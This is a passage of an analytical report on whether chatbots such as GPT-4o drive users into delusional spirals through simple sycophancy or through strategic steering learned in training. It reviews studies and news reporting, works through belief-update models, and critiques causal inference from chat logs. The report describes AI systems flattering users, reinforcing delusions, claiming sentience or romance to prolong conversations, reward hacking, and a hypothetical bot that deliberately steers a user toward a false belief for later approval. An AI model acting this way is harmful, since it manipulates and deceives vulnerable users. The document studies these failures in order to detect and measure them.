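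So far this is the compounding account, in which more weight on immediate approval produced a more agreeable model. But OpenAI also chose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many candidates and narrowed them down to a handful. The company then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

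The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released HH anyway because it had done well with users.

A user's return the next day is clearly a later reward, and its horizon is far longer than that of a five-turn training conversation. But choosing between versions is a weak way to teach a policy to steer. Picking one of eight candidates supplies at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, which is enough to favour a version that already has some tendency to steer but far too little to build an elaborate strategy from nothing. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Krueger and colleagues' procedure selected repeatedly within one training run.

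The test results also fit both explanations. People who enjoy flattery will rate it highly and come back for more, so HH could have won on both measures without ever giving up approval for a later gain. Its higher return rate would be better evidence of steering if HH had lost the side-by-side comparisons.

Withdrawing HH didn't end the problem, because OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi in May, after HH was withdrawn, so that update cannot explain his spiral. If he was using the default model, he was talking to GG.

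OpenAI announced, as one of its remedies, that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this could help or harm. Many users quickly came to hate HH's flattery. For them it resembles clickbait, and measuring satisfaction over a longer period would reveal the harm. But a user who has come to believe that he is saving the world may report great satisfaction for weeks. For users like him, training on long-term satisfaction would reward the change in the user that the steering account describes.

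### Comparing the two kinds of training

Two studies from 2026 compared single-turn and multi-turn training directly. In May, Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small open model both ways. In the multi-turn version, two language-model judges scored each whole conversation, which had at most five user messages. The judges were given the simulated user's goal. The single-turn version used the same judges and scoring rubric, but the model being trained wrote individual replies to histories from real conversations.

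The results depended on which model simulated the user during training. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the single-turn assistant won 57–63% of comparisons against three assistants that had trained with a language model prompted to act as a user. It tied with a fourth assistant, whose simulated user the researchers had fine-tuned on real people's messages. In full simulated conversations, this fourth, multi-turn assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-turn one with all five simulated users.

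That small, consistent lead fits the idea that training over a longer horizon teaches an assistant to give replies whose benefit comes later. But the multi-turn assistant was also trained on its own conversation histories and with different user messages, so the horizon may not be the cause. The lead also isn't evidence of steering, because judges who hold the user's original goal fixed have little reason to reward a reply for changing what the user wants.

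Suh and colleagues' other results suggest that steering that reliably works on a simulated user may have no effect on a real one. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. When 283 people tried the assistants, they preferred this one to the untrained model just 51% of the time. Knowing that a developer used multi-turn training therefore isn't enough to infer that the released model can steer its users.

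Baldo and colleagues' October study looked at reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. They used a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences to score replies from a model playing a counsellor. Under single-turn training, the reward scores kept rising, while the counsellor model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.4. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It also learned to stack several questions in one message and to end with a question offering two options.

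The researchers had some reason to expect multi-turn training to help, because a reward model that has three earlier replies beginning with "Okay" in its input might give a fourth a lower score. But the curves were much the same as in single-turn training. Scores rose while the benchmark result first improved and then declined, and the policy exploited some of the same weaknesses, including stacked questions and questions built around options. When the researchers went back to single-turn training with a retrained reward model, the policy found mostly different exploits. The evidence is only suggestive because there was one run of each kind, but the exploits seem to have depended more on what the reward model scored highly than on how many turns counted.

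A closing question in a transcript is poor evidence that training rewarded the model over many turns, even when it looks like a hook to keep the user talking. One message, for example, ends by asking whether he would like to explore the formula's military uses or its effect on gravity. Baldo and colleagues' policy learned questions of that form when its reward counted no later turns. Suh and colleagues are right that single-turn training doesn't reward a question for the answer it brings, but a reward model can still score questions highly whatever answers they bring.

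Neither study's later scores came from the person whom the earlier replies might have changed. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the Georgia Institute of Technology, does take its scores from the user in the conversation, though that user is simulated. The simulated user privately rates each reply from 1 to 5 before writing its next message, and the assistant trains to maximize the average rating over the conversation. This is close to Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward, under which the theorem predicts steering if the horizon is long enough and changed users give higher scores.

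Training in this way raised the share of benchmark requirements that a small assistant met from 29% to 41%. Training with a separate judge achieved about the same result but used more than twice the computation, which gives developers a practical reason to adopt the new method. But Naous and colleagues tested the assistant on individual replies and didn't examine whether it had learned to make its simulated users easier to please. Williams and colleagues had earlier shown that simulated users' ratings can teach manipulation, but their conversations lasted a single exchange.

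### What developers have made public

According to OpenAI's outline of its training, it gives the model a prompt, rates the responses and makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. This sounds like single-turn training, and Baldo and colleagues observe that developers typically train policies on one user-facing reply at a time. However, a prompt can contain a long conversation history, and OpenAI didn't specify whether scores from later turns ever count towards an earlier reply, how it weights the signals, or whether a thumbs-up counts for one message or the whole conversation.

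The account is also from May 2025 and concerns a model that OpenAI replaced as the default that August with GPT-5, which validated users less. OpenAI still had a commercial interest in return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that the product is useful. A business target can influence which candidate model a company releases, even though it is not a training reward.

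An evaluator with inside access could learn much more than an outsider reading these posts. The training code would show whether replies were rewarded for scores on later turns, how many turns ahead that reward extended, and whether the scores came from a fixed judge or from the user. Release records would show how often the company chose between versions by return rate, and whether the chosen versions were also the ones users liked best at first sight.

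If training never credited an earlier reply with later scores, and how often users returned played no part in choosing between model versions, the usual incentive for strategic steering would be absent, though Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs are a reason not to rule steering out completely. If later scores did count and came from users whom the model could change, the incentive was present. Finding out whether the model had learned to pursue it would still require testing the model's behaviour.

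## Calculating how far agreement alone can take a user

An assistant that only agrees can make a user certain of something false. Chandra and colleagues' February 2026 model can be used to calculate how often this would happen. That rate is a baseline for any claim of steering, because a conversation that agreement alone would have produced is not evidence that the assistant steered.

### One round of conversation

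The model covers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, but the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are safe, she voices that view 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
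3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate π has nothing to do with the policy, for which researchers happen to use the same letter.

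The user updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds on a claim by how much likelier each report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Because she assumes that the bot reports facts at random, a report that supports the claim multiplies her odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a report that opposes it divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she reaches 98.9% confidence when supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by 11, and 99.2% when they outnumber them by 12. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer, at which point she might, for example, cancel a vaccination appointment.

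The third step ignores later rounds, so the bot isn't trying to convince the user of either answer. A sycophantic reply supports whichever answer she has just voiced, true or false. The spiral arises because each supporting reply makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again, which brings another supporting reply.

### How often users become certain of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. With an impartial bot (π = 0), very few users became certain of the false answer, and those who did had happened to see many true facts that favored it. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1, where the bot always flatters. Such a bot passes on no real evidence, so the other half of its users became certain of the truth by luck.

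At π = 1, the user's first stated opinion is less decisive than the paper suggests, because she may state the other one next. Under the model's rules, a user who states the false answer first ends up certain of it about 74% of the time, rising to about 90% if she states it twice in a row at the start.

To separate sycophancy from ordinary error, the researchers also ran a bot that invented reports just as often but chose them at random. It too made some users certain of the false answer, but the sycophantic bot did so significantly more often at every value of π above zero. A third bot never invented anything, but when sycophantic, it reported whichever of its two true facts better supported the user's opinion. Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1.

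The model is simple enough to calculate such rates directly. The table gives the chance that a trusting, initially undecided user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer if there is no limit on rounds. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers the figures, especially in the last two columns, where beliefs move more slowly.

| Sycophancy or error rate | Invents support for the user's opinion | Invents reports at random | Selects true facts that support the user's opinion |
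|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 9% | 6% |

Random errors weaken the evidence but leave it supporting the truth on balance, whereas sycophancy can tip it towards the false answer. Once π exceeds 1/6, a user who firmly believes the false answer will receive more reports that support it than oppose it, so on average the conversation moves her further from the truth. The threshold is higher for the truthful bot, at 5/12, because it can support the false answer only when at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64% of the time.

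As a rough guide to real models, Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval's measurements, which put π at 50% to 70%. By the same calculation, these rates would eventually make 31% to 40% of undecided users certain of a falsehood. Far fewer chatbot users have become deluded, so these figures are not forecasts. SycEval measured how models answered test questions, and few people spend a hundred rounds on one question with no prior opinion and no other source of information.

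The outcome depends heavily on the user's prior opinion. Suppose a user starts 88% sure of the true answer, which is five net confirmations from even odds. Even if the bot always flatters her, she has less than a 0.1% chance of ending up certain of the false answer, compared with 50% for an undecided user. In this model, agreement can harden a weak opinion but almost never overturns a firm one. If a chatbot regularly talked users out of firm opinions, the model would not explain it.

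### Users who suspect flattery

The user in these calculations reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates π as she goes along. Far fewer of these users became certain of the false answer. According to PPC Land, the chart of their results has a scale that goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for trusting users. But the rate was still significantly above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because constant flattery is easy to detect.

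The truthful bot was more effective against informed users than the one that invented its reports. The researchers suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications do. Suspicion also has a drawback, because a user who correctly concludes that the bot is unreliable ignores most of what it reports, including the true parts, and remains close to 50%.

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated these simulations and found that at a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of trusting users and almost no informed users reached false certainty. He then had each user talk to a friend. The informed users shifted their friends' beliefs 85% to 95% as much as the trusting users did. But Konigsberg measured the shift against what the friend would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial bot, so a user who failed to learn the truth, and therefore had little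 to pass on, would also count as a source of distortion.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a test of a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how sure they were, and a GPT-5.1 chatbot then offered another example. In one condition, the chatbot chose examples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12. Every example was genuine, much like the facts that Chandra and colleagues' truthful bot selects.

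Only 8.4% of these participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. When GPT-5.1 was free to choose the examples, 5.9% found it, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. The experiment is evidence that selective confirmation stops people from correcting a mistake, but the typical session lasted just over five minutes, so it isn't evidence that selective confirmation can produce a delusion.

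In their model, the chatbot answers each user with an example typical of the hypothesis she has stated. Batista and Griffiths also proved that each user then grows surer of her own hypothesis, which polarises the group, but the average belief across all users stays the same.

### A bot that looks ahead

Chandra and colleagues did not model a bot that steers. The variant below is the reasoning of this report's author, and its approval scores are made up.

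This example has the same trusting user and the same rule for updating beliefs, but the question is now whether a pattern he has noticed in the digits of pi is a great discovery (the grand belief) or a coincidence (the sober belief). If he voices the grand belief and the bot supports it, he gives the reply an approval of 1. If he voices the sober belief and the bot supports it, he gives 0.6, because the conversation is duller. He gives any reply that contradicts him 0.4.

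A bot that considers only the current round will always agree, because agreeing earns 1 or 0.6 and not agreeing earns 0.4. It is therefore identical to Chandra and colleagues' bot at π = 1. Half of its undecided users end up at each extreme, and it earns 0.8 per round on average.

Now suppose that later rounds count too, and that an undecided user voices the sober belief. Contradicting him lowers the bot's approval by 0.2 but makes him 60% likely to voice the grand belief in the next round, compared with 40% if the bot agrees. Supporting the grand belief brings 0.4 more approval than supporting the sober one, so this difference of 20 percentage points raises expected approval by 0.08. If the bot agrees with him from then on, the difference grows to 23 points in the second later round and 26 in the third, bringing the total gain to 0.17 and then 0.28. The gain exceeds the initial loss of 0.2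 only in the third later round, so the bot will contradict him if its reward horizon includes three later rounds but agree with him if it includes only two.

A bot that supports the grand belief in every round will make any undecided user more than 99% sure of it after 12 rounds. Over 100 rounds, this bot gets an average of 98.8 in approval, compared with 80 for a bot that always agrees with the user. A user who starts 88% sure that the pattern is a coincidence also becomes more than 99% sure of the grand belief after 17 rounds, although a bot that always agreed would almost never have moved him to it.

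The user's early opinions influence where the agreeing bot takes him, while the look-ahead bot steers every user towards whichever belief earns more approval later, whether true or false. If users who held the sober belief gave higher approval, the look-ahead bot would talk people out of their grand theories. If both beliefs earned equal approval, constant agreement would earn the maximum in every round, and the two bots would be indistinguishable.

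This variant makes steering look easier than it is, because the user finds a contradiction as credible as agreement and never leaves. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026), a paper on emotional support chatbots, models a user who leaves unless she thinks it likely enough that she needs support. The developer decides during training how often the chatbot will send each message to users who need support and to users who don't. Suppose that 30% of users need support and that a user stays if she thinks the chance that she does is at least 50%. An honest chatbot would keep 30% of users. A chatbot that told everyone in need, plus three in seven of the others, that they needed support would keep 60%, because half the users it told this would actually need support.

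Here too, beliefs move in the rewarded direction, regardless of what the user thought at first. But the chatbot sends one message and the user makes one decision, so apart from whether she stays, later turns don't affect the reward. Rewarding engagement right after each reply can therefore make different users' beliefs drift in the same direction, so a shared drift doesn't show that training used a long reward horizon.

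Allan Brooks's conversation doesn't fit the simplest agreeing bot very well. In Chandra and colleagues' model, when a user voices a doubt, a sycophantic reply supports it. But ChatGPT reassured Brooks each time he asked for a reality check. A look-ahead bot would have done this if Brooks gave more approval when he believed than when he doubted. So would a bot that agreed with what he evidently hoped to hear, or one that stayed consistent with what it had already written. His requests are therefore evidence against a bot that validates only the user's latest literal opinion, which is a narrower version of the compounding account than most people would defend.

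### What the baseline leaves out

Because the model contains only one yes-or-no question, it can represent growing confidence but not increasingly extreme claims. Brooks went from a question about pi to the claim that a formula could power a levitation beam. Explaining this by agreement alone would require a chain of such questions, with each accepted claim making the next one plausible.

The bot is also the user's only source. A user who has reached 99.2% confidence in the false answer needs 12 net reports of the truth to return to even odds. An impartial bot supplies about one net report every five rounds, so this would take about 60 rounds on average. A single outside fact could have the same effect if it were 130 times as likely under the true answer as under the false one and she trusted it.

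Nor do beliefs fade in the model. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add both fading and outside evidence. They track the logarithm of the user's odds on the delusional view, H, which is zero when she is undecided. In the balanced case, without outside evidence, it changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

where sinh H is (e^H − e^−H)/2. The first term is the push from the conversation. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much she likes flattery. The second term is her own tendency to drift back to indecision, and r sets its strength. If a is below 2r, she returns to indecision however much the assistant flatters her. Above 2r, a slight lean in either direction grows until she settles on that side.

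Where she settles depends on how far a exceeds this threshold. At twice the threshold, the equation gives about 90% confidence, and reaching 99% would take feedback about 11 times the threshold. This result is much less alarming than Chandra and colleagues', in which every confirmation has a permanent effect. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how quickly real users' beliefs fade, which can't be determined from the equation without measured values of a and r.

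Ghosh and colleagues also propose a practical check for sycophancy. A user starts several separate conversations nearly undecided, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others, and sees whether the bot supplies conflicting evidence. The same check could help distinguish sycophancy from steering, because the agreeing bot would support both leanings, while the look-ahead bot in the pi example would argue for the discovery in every conversation if its horizon were long enough.

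Finally, Chandra and colleagues hold π constant, so only the user's side of the loop compounds. A real model's agreement may also grow over the conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), which extends this line of work to people with other social influences, describes a model by Gallacher in which the bot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, which made the spiral faster.

### Feedback in both directions

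Dohnány and colleagues' theory has no fixed sycophancy rate, because the user's messages also change the chatbot's replies. To illustrate this loop, they had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions about it. Across 300 simulations, each one's paranoia increased the other's.

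The experiment shows that the loop can run, but Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. GPT-4o-mini generated both sides of the conversation, so its tendencies could appear in both. The personas were meant to imitate what a chatbot might become after a long conversation, so the researchers supplied part of the change that the theory is supposed to explain. Mehta and colleagues' estimates from real chat logs are better evidence that influence runs both ways.

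The theory is more informative about who is at risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, which psychiatrists call jumping to conclusions. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who counted every report twice would multiply her odds by 2.25 each time and pass 99% confidence after six net confirmations instead of twelve. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, so they may have fewer chances to check a belief with someone else.

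*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the theory's name because in the classical *folie à deux*, a person with a genuine psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a fair objection to the psychiatric analogy, but it doesn't affect the feedback loop, which requires only that each side's messages change the other's.

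If this loop operates in a given model, the fixed-π calculations will underestimate the escalation that agreement can cause. If users escalate faster than those calculations predict, the speed alone therefore doesn't show that the model is steering them. Agreement would be a much less plausible explanation if users consistently moved towards the belief that led to more approval later, including users who began with the opposite view.

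## Measuring in real transcripts who influences whom

How far agreement can take a user depends on how long its effects last and on whether the assistant's earlier replies make further agreement more likely. Chat logs contain evidence on both. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They found these people through the Human Line Project and contacts in the media. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the researchers could not identify the model for the other eight.

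### Four influences that build up and fade

A language model first labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that the message seemed to express sincere belief in something impossible or highly implausible. The model marked 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' as endorsing a delusion. The rest of the analysis uses only this sequence of yes-or-no labels.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts each label from the earlier ones. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 doubles the odds. For a chatbot's reply,

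log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

where α_C is the chatbot's baseline, z_HC is the accumulated influence of the human's messages on the chatbot, and z_CC is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's own messages. Each β converts an accumulated influence into log-odds. The equation for the user's messages has the same form, with the paths CH (chatbot on human) and HH (human on himself).

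Each accumulated influence changes by the rule

z_t = e^(−λ) (z_(t−1) + u_t)

where t counts only the messages of the speaker on the receiving end. On a self-influence path, the impulse u_t is 1 if that speaker's previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. On a path between speakers, it is the number of endorsing messages the other speaker has sent since then. The decay rate λ differs by path, and the half-life is ln 2 / λ. All four influences return to zero when a new conversation begins.

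The rule adds each new impulse before applying the decay, so a message's influence has already faded once when it first has any effect. This matters most for the human's influence on the chatbot, which has by far the largest coefficient, 5.68. With a λ of 1.51, only 22% of an impulse survives the first step, so a user's delusional message adds 5.68 × 0.22, or about 1.25, to the log-odds of a delusional reply, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A delusional message from the chatbot itself has a coefficient of 1.25. It adds 0.95 to the log-odds for the chatbot's next reply and multiplies the odds by 2.6. The user's immediate influence is therefore larger, but by much less than the coefficients suggest.

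| Path | β | Half-life, in messages | First effect of one message | Ceiling after a long run | Mean influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 1.09 |
| Human on himself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Human on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |

The last three columns are in log-odds. The first effects and ceilings follow from the paper's average estimates and the rule above.

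### How a run of messages adds up

About 76% of a chatbot's influence on itself carries over from one reply to the next. If it endorses a delusion in every reply and the first endorsement has an effect of 1, the total effect is 1.76 after two replies and 2.34 after three. The total approaches 1/(1 − e^(−λ)), or about 4.2, where e^(−λ) is the fraction that carries over. For the human's influence on the chatbot, the limit is only 1.3, because 78% of the influence disappears at each step. A user who voices a delusion ten times in a row therefore influences the tenth reply barely more than the second.

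These totals are multiples of the first effect. The accumulated influence z is smaller because each impulse has already faded once. It levels off at about 3.2 for the chatbot's self-influence and 0.28 for the human's influence on the chatbot. Multiplying these limits by β gives the ceilings in the table.

An average chatbot endorses a delusion in about 7% of its replies when there are no earlier delusional messages in the conversation. This rises to at most 28% if the user has voiced a delusion in every message but the chatbot has not yet endorsed any. It is about 80% if the chatbot has endorsed delusions in a long, unbroken run of replies and the user has voiced none.

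The run of endorsements can also end. If the chatbot then sends one reply that endorses nothing, and the user still voices no delusion, the chance of an endorsement in the next reply drops to about 60%. After a second such reply, it is about 43%. By this calculation, two or three replies without an endorsement make further endorsements much less likely. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful message, as well as whether it avoids sending one.

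In the actual logs, the chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09, enough to triple the odds of an endorsement. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages it was above 2, which raises the odds more than sevenfold. It also changed slowly. Its level at one reply still correlated with its level 17 replies later, while the correlation for the human's influence on the chatbot lasted only four replies.

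The chatbots influenced themselves more than the users influenced themselves, partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often. A path's average influence is roughly its ceiling multiplied by the share of messages that endorse a delusion. For the chatbots' influence on themselves, this gives 3.9 × 0.286, or 1.1, close to the reported figure. If the chatbots had endorsed delusions only as often as the users did, their influence on themselves would have been about 0.6, compared with roughly 0.46 for the users. After adjusting for how often each endorsed delusions, the chatbots were therefore only somewhat more persistent than the users.

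### Continuing a story and agreeing with a user

Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as the influence that the user and the chatbot have on each other, and they conclude that the chatbot's consistency with itself did more than this mutual influence to sustain delusions. This result counts against the narrow version of the compounding account, in which the model only echoes the user's latest opinion, but it fits the version in which the model builds on its own earlier agreement.

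Language models continue their own mistakes even when there is no user to please. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long step-by-step tasks, models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, and that larger models were no less prone to this. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models read an incorrect draft before solving a puzzle, and the draft generally affected their solutions even when they had correctly judged it wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's success rate on a spatial problem without earlier mistakes in its history hardly predicted its success rate with two mistaken replies there.

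Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself in the chat logs may still be agreement with the user. Under the labelling instructions, a message counts as endorsing a delusion only if it does so explicitly. If a user asks how to power his levitation beam, the question does not count, but a reply explaining how to power it does, because it treats the beam as real. The chatbot then appears in the labels to be repeating its own earlier claim, although a reader would see it going along with the user's premise.

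A persistent steering strategy would produce the same pattern as compounding sycophancy. Suppose training had taught a model to encourage grand theories because users who believed in them gave higher ratings later. The model would endorse the theory about as strongly at the fortieth reply as at the thirtieth, whatever the user had just written. In a series of labels, this would look like strong self-influence with a long half-life. Fitting a curve to the original logs cannot distinguish the two explanations, but deleting the model's earlier endorsements and replaying the logs to it could help.

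### Why prediction over time is not proof of cause

To check whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the path from chatbot to human. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic, twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the full model (−128,698.67) and the reduced one (−130,192.91), was 2988.49. The full model has three more parameters (the path's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate), so if the path had no effect, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only about one time in 20.

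The value is this large mostly because there is so much data. Across the 180,921 user messages, the full model gave the correct label a probability about 0.8% higher on average. The chatbots' messages clearly help predict what users write next, but only slightly for a typical message.

This is a version of a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" another if the past of both predicts the second better than the second's own past alone. Concluding that the first actually causes the second also requires assuming that nothing outside the data influences both, which *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls causal sufficiency. Mehta and colleagues accept that their method is vulnerable to such outside influences.

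The topic of a conversation is an obvious candidate for such an outside influence. Their model gives each person a separate baseline, but not each conversation. Suppose half of someone's chats are about cosmic prophecies and half are about recipes. The chatbot endorses a delusion in 50% of its replies about prophecies and 2% of those about recipes, and no reply affects another. In the pooled chats, 48% of endorsements are followed by another endorsement, compared with 18% of sober replies. The analysis would show self-influence even though there is none. *On the Equivalence Between Temporal and Static Graph Representations for Observational Predictions* (2021) makes the general point that a fixed hidden factor can produce exactly the same conditional probabilities as influence over time.

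A hidden factor that changes over time can also make one speaker falsely appear to influence the other. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) gives the example of an unseen cause that affects one series after two steps and another after four. The first series then predicts the second without influencing it. In a chat, the unseen cause could be the user's growing belief. He might start with leading questions, which the labels don't capture, and the chatbot would respond by endorsing the belief. A few messages later, he would state it outright. The chatbot would then appear to have given him the belief, though he held it before either of them stated it.

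Finding influence in both directions doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) recommends discarding pairs of series in which each predicts the other, because a hidden common cause easily produces that pattern. That rule would also discard every real feedback loop, so it is no use for studying them. But it does show that a two-way result is easier to get by accident than a one-way result, even though it sounds like the stronger finding.

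The labelling model was given the three messages before each target message and instructed to count references to earlier delusional beliefs, both of which would tend to make neighbouring labels alike. It also made many mistakes. When it marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed 67% of the time, compared with 75% for chatbot messages. If the labels on a user's messages are a poor record of what he believed, the labels on the chatbot's replies can provide more evidence of his beliefs. They would then help predict the label on his next message even if the replies had no effect on him.

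Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour would provide the best evidence, but that deliberately drawing people into long delusions would be unethical. Researchers may still be able to learn more from existing logs. Giving every conversation its own baseline would remove fixed differences in topic, and labelling leading questions would capture some of the belief that the present labels miss.

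### Whose conversations these are

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which draws on the same 19 people, reports that one participant's log contains 121,415 messages and another's 67,759, which together make up 48% of the data. The smallest log has 125 messages. Mehta and colleagues let the strength of each influence vary between people but estimated a single decay rate per path for everyone, so the half-lives may largely describe a few very heavy users.

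The researchers also selected people because something had gone wrong. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and people who shrugged off a chatbot's praise for their theories would have had no reason to join a support group. The estimates therefore can't show how often an endorsement fails to persuade. They also don't show the effect of pushback, because the model doesn't distinguish a correction from any other message that endorses nothing, such as a remark about the weather.

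The statistical model probably underestimates how long chatbots' influence on users lasts, because it resets the influences at the start of each conversation, and the median conversation had only 14 messages. If a user goes to bed convinced and is still convinced when he opens a new chat in the morning, the model starts him again at his baseline.

### What goes with longer conversations

If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it would be natural to look for steering in the behaviours that go with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* found several such behaviours. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied sentience also went with longer conversations.

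To get these figures, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × label + b₂ × fraction of the conversation completed

separately for each type of message, with the label equal to 1 if the message was of that type and 0 otherwise. The last term is meant to make comparisons fair, since fewer messages remain near the end. But halfway through a 1,000-message conversation there are always 500 messages left, and halfway through a 100-message one there are always 50. At the same fraction completed, a longer remainder just means a longer conversation in total, including the part before the romantic message. The result therefore shows that romance occurs in long conversations, without showing that it makes them long.

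The correlation may arise because people stay for a chatbot that seems to love them or to have a mind of its own, and a model trained on whether users stayed could learn to present itself that way. Long conversations may also lead to these topics, since intimacy takes time to develop and a model's safeguards may weaken as the conversation grows. The user's purpose matters too, because someone looking for a romantic partner will write more than someone looking for a recipe. The researchers acknowledge both directions, writing that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

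Differences between users probably explain part of it. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 21% of their messages in the logs, but the average across participants was only 9%, so romance was concentrated among the people who wrote most. The equation compares messages from different people without adjusting for who wrote them.

The order of events doesn't consistently show the chatbot leading either. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do so within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Here the chatbot seems to be following the user. In another case, both contributed to the romance. A participant who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play one of its characters. The participant was already attached to the character, but fell for the chatbot only after it produced love letters.

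A better method would be to take one person's conversations that reached, say, fifty messages and check whether those that had already turned romantic by then went on longer. The romance would then at least have come before the extra messages. Even a clear result would show only that an incentive existed, not that the model had learned to pursue it.

The labels are also much more reliable for some behaviours than for others. The researchers checked 20 messages for each behaviour. Their labelling model agreed well with human raters on a chatbot's romantic interest and claims of sentience, with a kappa of about 0.9, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For crediting users or their ideas with grand significance, kappa was 0.24, and the raters accepted only four of the 13 messages the labelling model had marked. So the finding that 37.5% of chatbot messages did this may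 well be too high.

### Equal totals with different timing

Another drawback of real logs is that people chose which chatbot they talked to. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues assigned the chatbots instead. They ran 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each, covering 14 opening messages and four versions of ChatGPT. These were GPT-4o and GPT-5, each accessed through both the ordinary chat interface and the API, the connection programmers use. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and was instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as pushback, sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

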